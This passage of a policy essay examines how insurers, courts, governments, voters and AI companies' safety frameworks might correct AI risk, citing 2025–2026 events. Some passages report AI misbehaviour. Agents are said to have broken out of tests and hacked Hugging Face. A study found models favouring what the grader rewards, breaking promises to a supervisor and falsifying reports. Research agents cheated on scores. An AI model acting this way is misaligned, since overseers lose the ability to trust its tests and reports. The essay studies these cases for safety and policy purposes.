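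American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The punitive damages here would also be 1,900 times the actual damage, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. In 1993 it had upheld an award 526 times the actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates might easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

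Some economists would object that companies receive only part of the benefit their products bring. If a system would earn its developer $5 billion but cause $10 billion in expected damage, a developer that had to pay for the damage would not release it, even if the system was worth another $100 billion to everyone else. This is a good argument for subsidising useful systems, but a weak one for letting companies ignore the damage, because ignoring it rewards dangerous systems as much as safe ones.

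### Insurers

Insurers have sometimes made a dangerous technology much safer. In 1865, boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana*, and more than a thousand people died. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected each boiler before the company insured it, and they could insist on repairs. They could learn from thousands of similar boilers, and an explosion at one factory did not cause explosions at others.

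Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts much of the industry's policy wording, made standard exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers.

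Insurers are worried partly because many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year, and almost never more than $140 million. If all the businesses use one model that has a 1 percent chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion when the model fails. A $1 billion reserve would cover the independent claims, but the shared failure would bankrupt the insurer.

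Other insurers have started to sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay if an AI product performs much worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, tests AI agents against a safety standard and links insurance to the results. The boiler inspectors did something similar. If a firm can get cheaper cover by buying an agent that rarely cheats, insurers could make figures like Gray Swan's affect prices, which customers alone might not do.

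Insurers are therefore beginning to correct the ordinary business risks of AI, but not the catastrophic ones. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so they could not pay for $10 trillion of harm even if they agreed to cover it.

An insurer's refusal to cover an AI system can still reduce risk if the customer decides not to use it. A hospital, for example, may not buy a system it cannot insure. But the developers of the most powerful models can continue without full cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims, because insurers were reluctant to offer enough protection.

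Much the same happened with nuclear power. In the 1950s American insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, far less than a serious accident could cause. Companies were unwilling to build reactors on those terms, so in 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million of public money per accident and limited companies' liability to that amount plus the insurance. Legislators could do the same for AI companies, or they could do the opposite and forbid the release of a powerful model until an insurer had agreed to cover it.

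## Governments and voters

Legislators will restrain AI companies only if they take the danger seriously, and many stories about AI catastrophe assume they won't. In late 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett called this the assumption of "an inattentive humanity" and argued that it was probably false.

One of the stories he criticised was by Marius Hobbhahn, who in 2022 imagined a medical AI model breaking into a large cluster of computers. In the story, people worry for a few days and then forget about it, as they might an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people would be much more alarmed, because everyone understands oil spills, while this harm would come from a new technology that was getting more powerful every year.

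Barnett expected a serious response for three reasons. People think ahead and often listen to experts. AI's abilities would grow visibly over several years, so researchers could demonstrate failures in weaker systems first. And almost everyone cares about not being killed by AI. He expected governments to tighten regulation as systems improved and public fear grew. His evidence included President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a British summit on the subject and hearings in Congress. All of these came when AI had done little harm, and he thought impressive new language models had prompted them more than campaigners had.

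He also made a checkable forecast, giving a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal numbers, or use a second model as a lie detector. He did not promise that such tests would work. He worried more about whether regulation would be good than about whether it would come. As an example of bad regulation, he cited a 1998 copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when the copying itself was legal.

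### How the forecast is doing

Biden's order required developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. An executive order shows only what one administration wants, so Biden's was weaker evidence about American society than it seemed in 2023.

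But Barnett was right about attention. The attack on Hugging Face closely resembled Hobbhahn's story, and people did not forget it in a few days. Four months later, when Representative Sara Jacobs and two colleagues published an outline of a federal AI safety law, she complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

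Attention to AI risk has not yet led to federal law. Barnett had said that many people imagined humanity "asleep at the wheel". In September 2026, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, used the same phrase in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* to ask whether Congress was failing. He admitted that Congress had already failed on social media.

About eight of the forecast's eleven years remain. If the chance of adoption is the same every year, three years without a law should lower a forecast of 75 percent, the middle of Barnett's range, only to between 63 and 64 percent. It could reasonably be higher, because Congress is much more interested now than it was in 2023.

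The closest thing to such a requirement is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. But developers can report only the deception they find, and the law does not specify which tests they must run to look for it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

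California may not be free to make all of those choices. Trump has signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Office of Representative Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation* describes the order as an attempt to impose a moratorium on those laws. Beyer and his colleagues proposed a bill to repeal the order. Barnett's argument assumes that government gradually increases its control over AI, but in this case the federal government was trying to reduce the states' control.

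### Waymo and the power of a permit

California regulates Waymo's driverless taxis through permits and reporting rules. The company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver, and another to carry the public. It must report collisions to the DMV within ten days. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV.

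On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the fault. In November it happened again. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. A video of the second incident went viral, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

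On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both of Waymo's permits until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

This process does well on most of the six questions. Road workers and police could see the fault, and the DMV had a duty to respond. The DMV could act at once because Waymo needs its permission to operate. California, by contrast, has to win a lawsuit before it can force OpenAI to change its practices. The first correction failed, and the second came 177 days after the May incidents. The delay was tolerable because a car in a construction zone endangers only a few people, and Waymo says nobody was hurt.

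A regulator that responds to alarming incidents will not always reduce the harm that matters most. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, and passengers now make the same trips in human-driven cars, the order could protect road workers and still increase the total number of injuries.

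### The withdrawal of two models in June

No American law requires a permit to release an advanced AI model. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote that the order laid the groundwork for good regulation but should have made the framework mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order gave officials broad discretion and avoided the ordinary rulemaking process.

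Within days the government used a much stronger power. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It cut off every customer from both models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A company that does not know its customers' nationalities has few other ways to comply with such an order.

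Anthropic restored access to its AI models on July 1, after the department relaxed the controls, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not clear why officials had changed their minds.

The episode shows that a government can stop the release of a model very quickly, even without a new law. This is evidence against the view that officials would be powerless against a large AI company. What problem the government was correcting is much less clear. Export controls keep technology away from foreigners, which makes sense if the worry is that foreign hackers will use a model. They do nothing about misalignment, because a misaligned model is no safer when all of its users are American. Outsiders also don't know why officials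 lifted the controls, so they can't check whether the danger had fallen first.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Secrecy gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials, which may be easier than making a model safer. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some others in the industry had begun to miss Biden's approach to regulation.

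### Promises with deadlines

Then, on September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

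The Accord had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

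Auditors might find problems that a company's managers would prefer to overlook, but the company hires them and can replace them. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

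The Accord is already useful because six competitors have promised to take similar precautions on the same dates, so each loses less ground to the others by complying. It would be more useful if someone other than the companies chose and paid the auditors.

### Three bills

Members of Congress have changed their AI proposals considerably in six months. In June a bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July two of the draft's supporters, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, backed the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, partly to avoid differing state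 rules.

By December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
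| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Barnett expected. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, so they might have examined systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. In the earlier model of delay, a harm that doubles every 3.6 months would grow to 32 times its original size in that time. Until the evaluators started work, the emergency power would help only if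 somebody else recognised the danger.

Regulators need time to hire experts and write standards, and a rushed standard could be worse than none. Congress could reduce the delay by letting evaluators into AI companies first and having regulators write the standards later, using what the evaluators learn.

The bills also have to pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. If the president vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

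Companies also try to influence which laws pass. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading of a leaked draft, but it is a reason to doubt that concern about AI will easily lead to strict laws, even when the companies say they want regulation.

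### Older powers and European law

Governments can sometimes act on AI risk without new laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the investigation could change how the company designs its models.

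The FTC can obtain documents that customers and journalists never see, and it can punish a company for saying that a product is safer than it is. But a company can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less. The process can also be very slow, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. In 2012 it settled a case against Facebook over broken privacy promises, and Facebook paid nothing. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that settlement.

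The European Union has gone further than the United States. Under its AI Act, passed in 2024, developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

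On paper, this gives good answers to the questions about detection and power. Companies may show that they comply by signing an official code of practice, which calls for them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the Act mainly concerns models offered in Europe. Its authority is much less clear over a model that an American company is still testing at home, and the July attack came from such tests.

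The European Parliament and the member states' governments have also backed postponing the rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason is that the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The delay does not affect the rules on systemic risk, but it suggests that even a willing government can take years to turn a law into instructions that engineers can follow.

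### What voters object to

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

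These votes show that people will act against the AI industry even when they have to give something up. Whether the votes also make AI less dangerous depends on how companies respond, and a company can build in a different town. Suppose the industry wants to build 50 new data centres, each in a different town, and 200 towns are suitable. If 40 refuse, the industry can still build all 50 in the remaining 160. Refusals would reduce the number built only if more than 150 towns refused, though fewer refusals would still push companies towards more expensive sites.

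A company can also give voters what they ask for without making its models any less dangerous. For example, it might resolve its neighbours' complaints by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water.

Pressure about one harm can sometimes correct another, as when American smog rules helped to get lead out of petrol. Something similar could happen with AI if enough towns refused data centres and computing power became scarce. Companies would then have to train new models more slowly, which would give governments more time. But scarcity could also make AI less safe, because monitoring like OpenAI's uses computing power, and a company short of it might cut monitoring before it cut training.

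Voters may also be bad at rewarding prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, but found that voters rewarded the president's party only for spending on relief after a disaster. A politician who prevents an AI catastrophe may get equally little credit.

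Unlike with floods, many voters already say they want prevention with AI. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. That is easy to say in a poll, and people may not vote for a slowdown when another candidate promises lower taxes or cheaper electricity. The votes on data centres are better evidence of what people will insist on, and so far those voters have mostly wanted to protect their towns.

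### Rivalry between the United States and China

Even a government that wants to restrain its own companies may hesitate if it thinks a rival government won't do the same. Pettit's point about central agencies applies here, because no world government can make the United States and China cooperate.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury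 secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

Whether two rivals need somebody above them depends on what each thinks it would gain by going ahead alone. Suppose that for each country restraint by both is worth 10, a race between them is worth 3, and holding back while the other races is worth nothing. Racing while the other holds back is worth 8, less than joint restraint, because even the winner might lose control of its own AI. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth

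8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q.

Restraint is therefore better when q is above 0.6. Inspections that raised each side's confidence from 50 to 70 percent would change both decisions, without any central agency. But if a government values winning the race alone at 12, racing is worth 3 + 9q, which is more than 10q for every possible q, so inspections would not change its decision. Its leaders would choose restraint only if they became more worried about AI or faced a penalty for racing.

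Rivals have made effective agreements in both kinds of situation. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make it expensive for countries to stay out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking each other at sea, and their navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, although the two countries remained enemies. The new channel for AI incidents could work similarly if both sides report their own failures.

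Two arms treaties show how much inspection matters. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each side's inspectors watched. (The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.) The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

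One government's rules can also spread without a treaty. California's order covered only its own freeways, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The European rules could similarly affect any AI company that wants European customers, but they would have little effect on a military laboratory or a non-European company that sells only in its own country.

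An agreement on advanced AI would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons in one respect. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are visible in satellite images, and specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, so inspectors would need access to the computers themselves. Even counting the chips is difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, over allegations that a customer had diverted the company's chips to China. Huang said he had not known about it.

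## AI companies correcting themselves

An AI company can look inside its own computers whenever it likes, while an inspector would need permission. The company usually sees a model misbehave before anyone else does, and it can retrain the model or switch it off without waiting for a court or a legislature.

### Learning from release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and using what happens to improve the next ones. OpenAI (2023) credited this practice with improving its safety work when it introduced its first safety framework. An early example was GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it released a small version in February and larger ones over the next nine months. It looked for misuse during that time and found little. Google (2026) says it also monitors its products after launch,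 using logs, user feedback and social media.

Releasing a model can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in tests. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a company that tests 10,000 conversations has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the first customers then have 10 million conversations, the company can expect about ten cases. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after users noticed what the tests had missed.

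This is a good way to find faults that do little damage each time, but a bad way to find out that a model will occasionally help somebody make a biological weapon, because one case could be a disaster. It also can't be used to find problems that occur before release, such as when agents still in testing broke into Hugging Face.

### A safety framework as a loop

Companies wrote safety frameworks to deal with dangers too serious to discover through their customers. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. A typical framework names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards that the company should have in place if a model has those abilities.

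OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its treatment of Astra in 2026 shows how self-correction works.

1. **Test.** In early August, OpenAI's tests showed large gains in Astra's ability to write software and attack computer systems.
2. **Threshold.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
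3. **Decision.** A group of OpenAI staff advises on safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides. OpenAI slowed its training that month and confirmed the rating on September 1.
4. **Safeguard.** The rating required stronger protections before release. OpenAI then tests whether the protections work, which starts the loop again.

The six questions get mixed answers.

| Question | Answer for OpenAI's framework |
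|---|---|
| What does it keep in bounds? | Severe harm from three kinds of ability |
| Who detects a departure? | Mostly OpenAI's own staff |
| What moves them to act? | Concern about harm, the company's reputation and some legal duties |
| Do they have the power? | Yes over OpenAI's models, no over anyone else's |
| Do they act in time? | Only if they test a model before it can do serious damage inside the company |
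| Does it work under the conditions AI creates? | Only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere |

The loop was quick in this case and took 25 days from the first public warning to the confirmed rating. But OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the top threshold did nothing to prevent that attack. The Decoder reports that a danger must also be measurable to count under the framework. This makes the rules easier to apply but leaves out any danger nobody can yet measure.

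Who does the testing matters a great deal. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

The legal duties are real but limited. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the European rules. Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework, including any commitment it finds too expensive, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

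### Rivals and rewrites

Competition is the most obvious reason to weaken a promise. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to allow it to lower its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

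Anthropic made a larger change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy in February with a version that no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

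ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that Google DeepMind thinks its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. Google's February 2025 framework said that Google's own use of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. This argument is fairly good for misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone make a chemical weapon, a criminal can use that model, so another company prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. The argument is worse for misalignment. If three companies each run a system with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 3 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 2 percent, even if the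 other two continue.

At all three companies, insiders can decide that a model is safe enough. OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse his decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. At Google, an internal forum approves model launches. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's current framework, criticises the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgment.

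A board's power to overrule a chief executive may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. A board that tried to enforce a safety threshold could face the same resistance, although this dispute was not about one.

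The companies have loosened some commitments since 2025 and tightened others.

| Date | Company | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No longer covers mass manipulation; may adjust to rivals | Covers misaligned models used inside the company |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause whatever rivals do | Adds regular risk reports, with outside review of some |
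| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | | Requires stronger security against insiders and well-funded groups |

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports the change on manipulation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* critiques the same revision. It welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company, but objects that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so weak evidence might be enough.

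Overall, the companies have promised to tell the public more while keeping more freedom to continue. That may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to document their safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI was still writing the rules to put this into practice.

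### When a model learns what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want, so developers cannot distinguish them with an ordinary test.

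Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who preferred double ones. The documents for another copy swapped these preferences. If each copy then used the quotation marks that its documents said the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the leaders'.

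The researchers needed the conflict because a model that learns only what the grader prefers might assume users want the same thing. They also set the grader against users and against an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader in every pairing. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

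Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The first condition shows that the later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what the grader rewarded. Someone who tested the models only in the second condition would conclude that training had made them more honest, because broken promises there fell from 24 to 9 percent. The models showed a similar pattern when tempted to falsify regulatory reports.

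These results come from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The models had not received the safety training that companies normally give before release. The method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so not finding grader-pleasing in another model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. Still, OpenAI helped to find and publish an unflattering fact about its own model, as a company that corrects itself should.

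The results also help explain why a test can stop measuring what its designers intended once a company uses it to shape training. Suppose we think a model has a 50 percent chance of being honest for the right reasons and is otherwise grader-pleasing. A model that is honest for the right reasons always passes an honesty test, while a grader-pleasing model passes 20 percent of the time. A pass should then raise our confidence that the model is honest for the right reasons to 83 percent. Now suppose the company trains the model on similar tests until even a grader-pleasing model would pass 95 percent of the time. A pass on the same test now raises our confidence only to 51 percent.

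Companies can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI has clarified which of Astra's alignment tests it built after training the model. But a model that recognises tests in general might recognise new ones too. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when its written reasoning did not mention one. Such signs are useful partly because the model has not learned to hide them. If a company trained its models to stop showing them, the models might still be aware of graders, and researchers might lose a way to detect it.

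### Whether AI can do the repairs

A company that detects a fault still has to fix it, and researchers are scarce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They chose ten faults with existing tests, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts, in small models that anyone can download. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them for up to 48 hours. The agents shared results with each other, but the researchers kept a further test hidden from them.

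The best methods reduced all ten faults on that hidden test and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best methods beat those ideas on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison somewhat favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 8 points better than it was. The hidden test is better evidence that the methods work, but it does not show that the agents are better researchers than people.

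In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model. After training on this data, that version scored 65 percent on a broad test of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72 percent. A company might therefore be able to use one model to correct a slightly more capable successor, at least for faults the company can measure.

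The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery". The researchers reported no methods produced by cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the results.

They also expect some repairs to be much slower. With half-hour training runs, an agent can try at most 96 methods one after another in 48 hours. If a fault appeared only after five days of work, the agent could try at most 73 in a year. If no test for a fault exists, agents have no score to improve.

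Somebody therefore has to decide which dangers matter and which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make such judgments. Experienced researchers scored AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-scoring proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher.

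Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model did not clearly beat chance. The researchers are an imperfect standard, since they disagreed almost a quarter of the time on pairs chosen for strong agreement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI research more generally. In a blinded comparison, experts thought the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in their chance of success.

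An AI that presents its work well but has poor judgment is dangerous if a company relies on it to check that the company's models are safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. The company would then be confident that it had fixed a model when it hadn't. Chen's experiment had a hidden test to expose such mistakes by the agents, but no equivalent test exists for a prediction about how a future model will behave when nobody can supervise it.

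### Employees who doubt that models are safe

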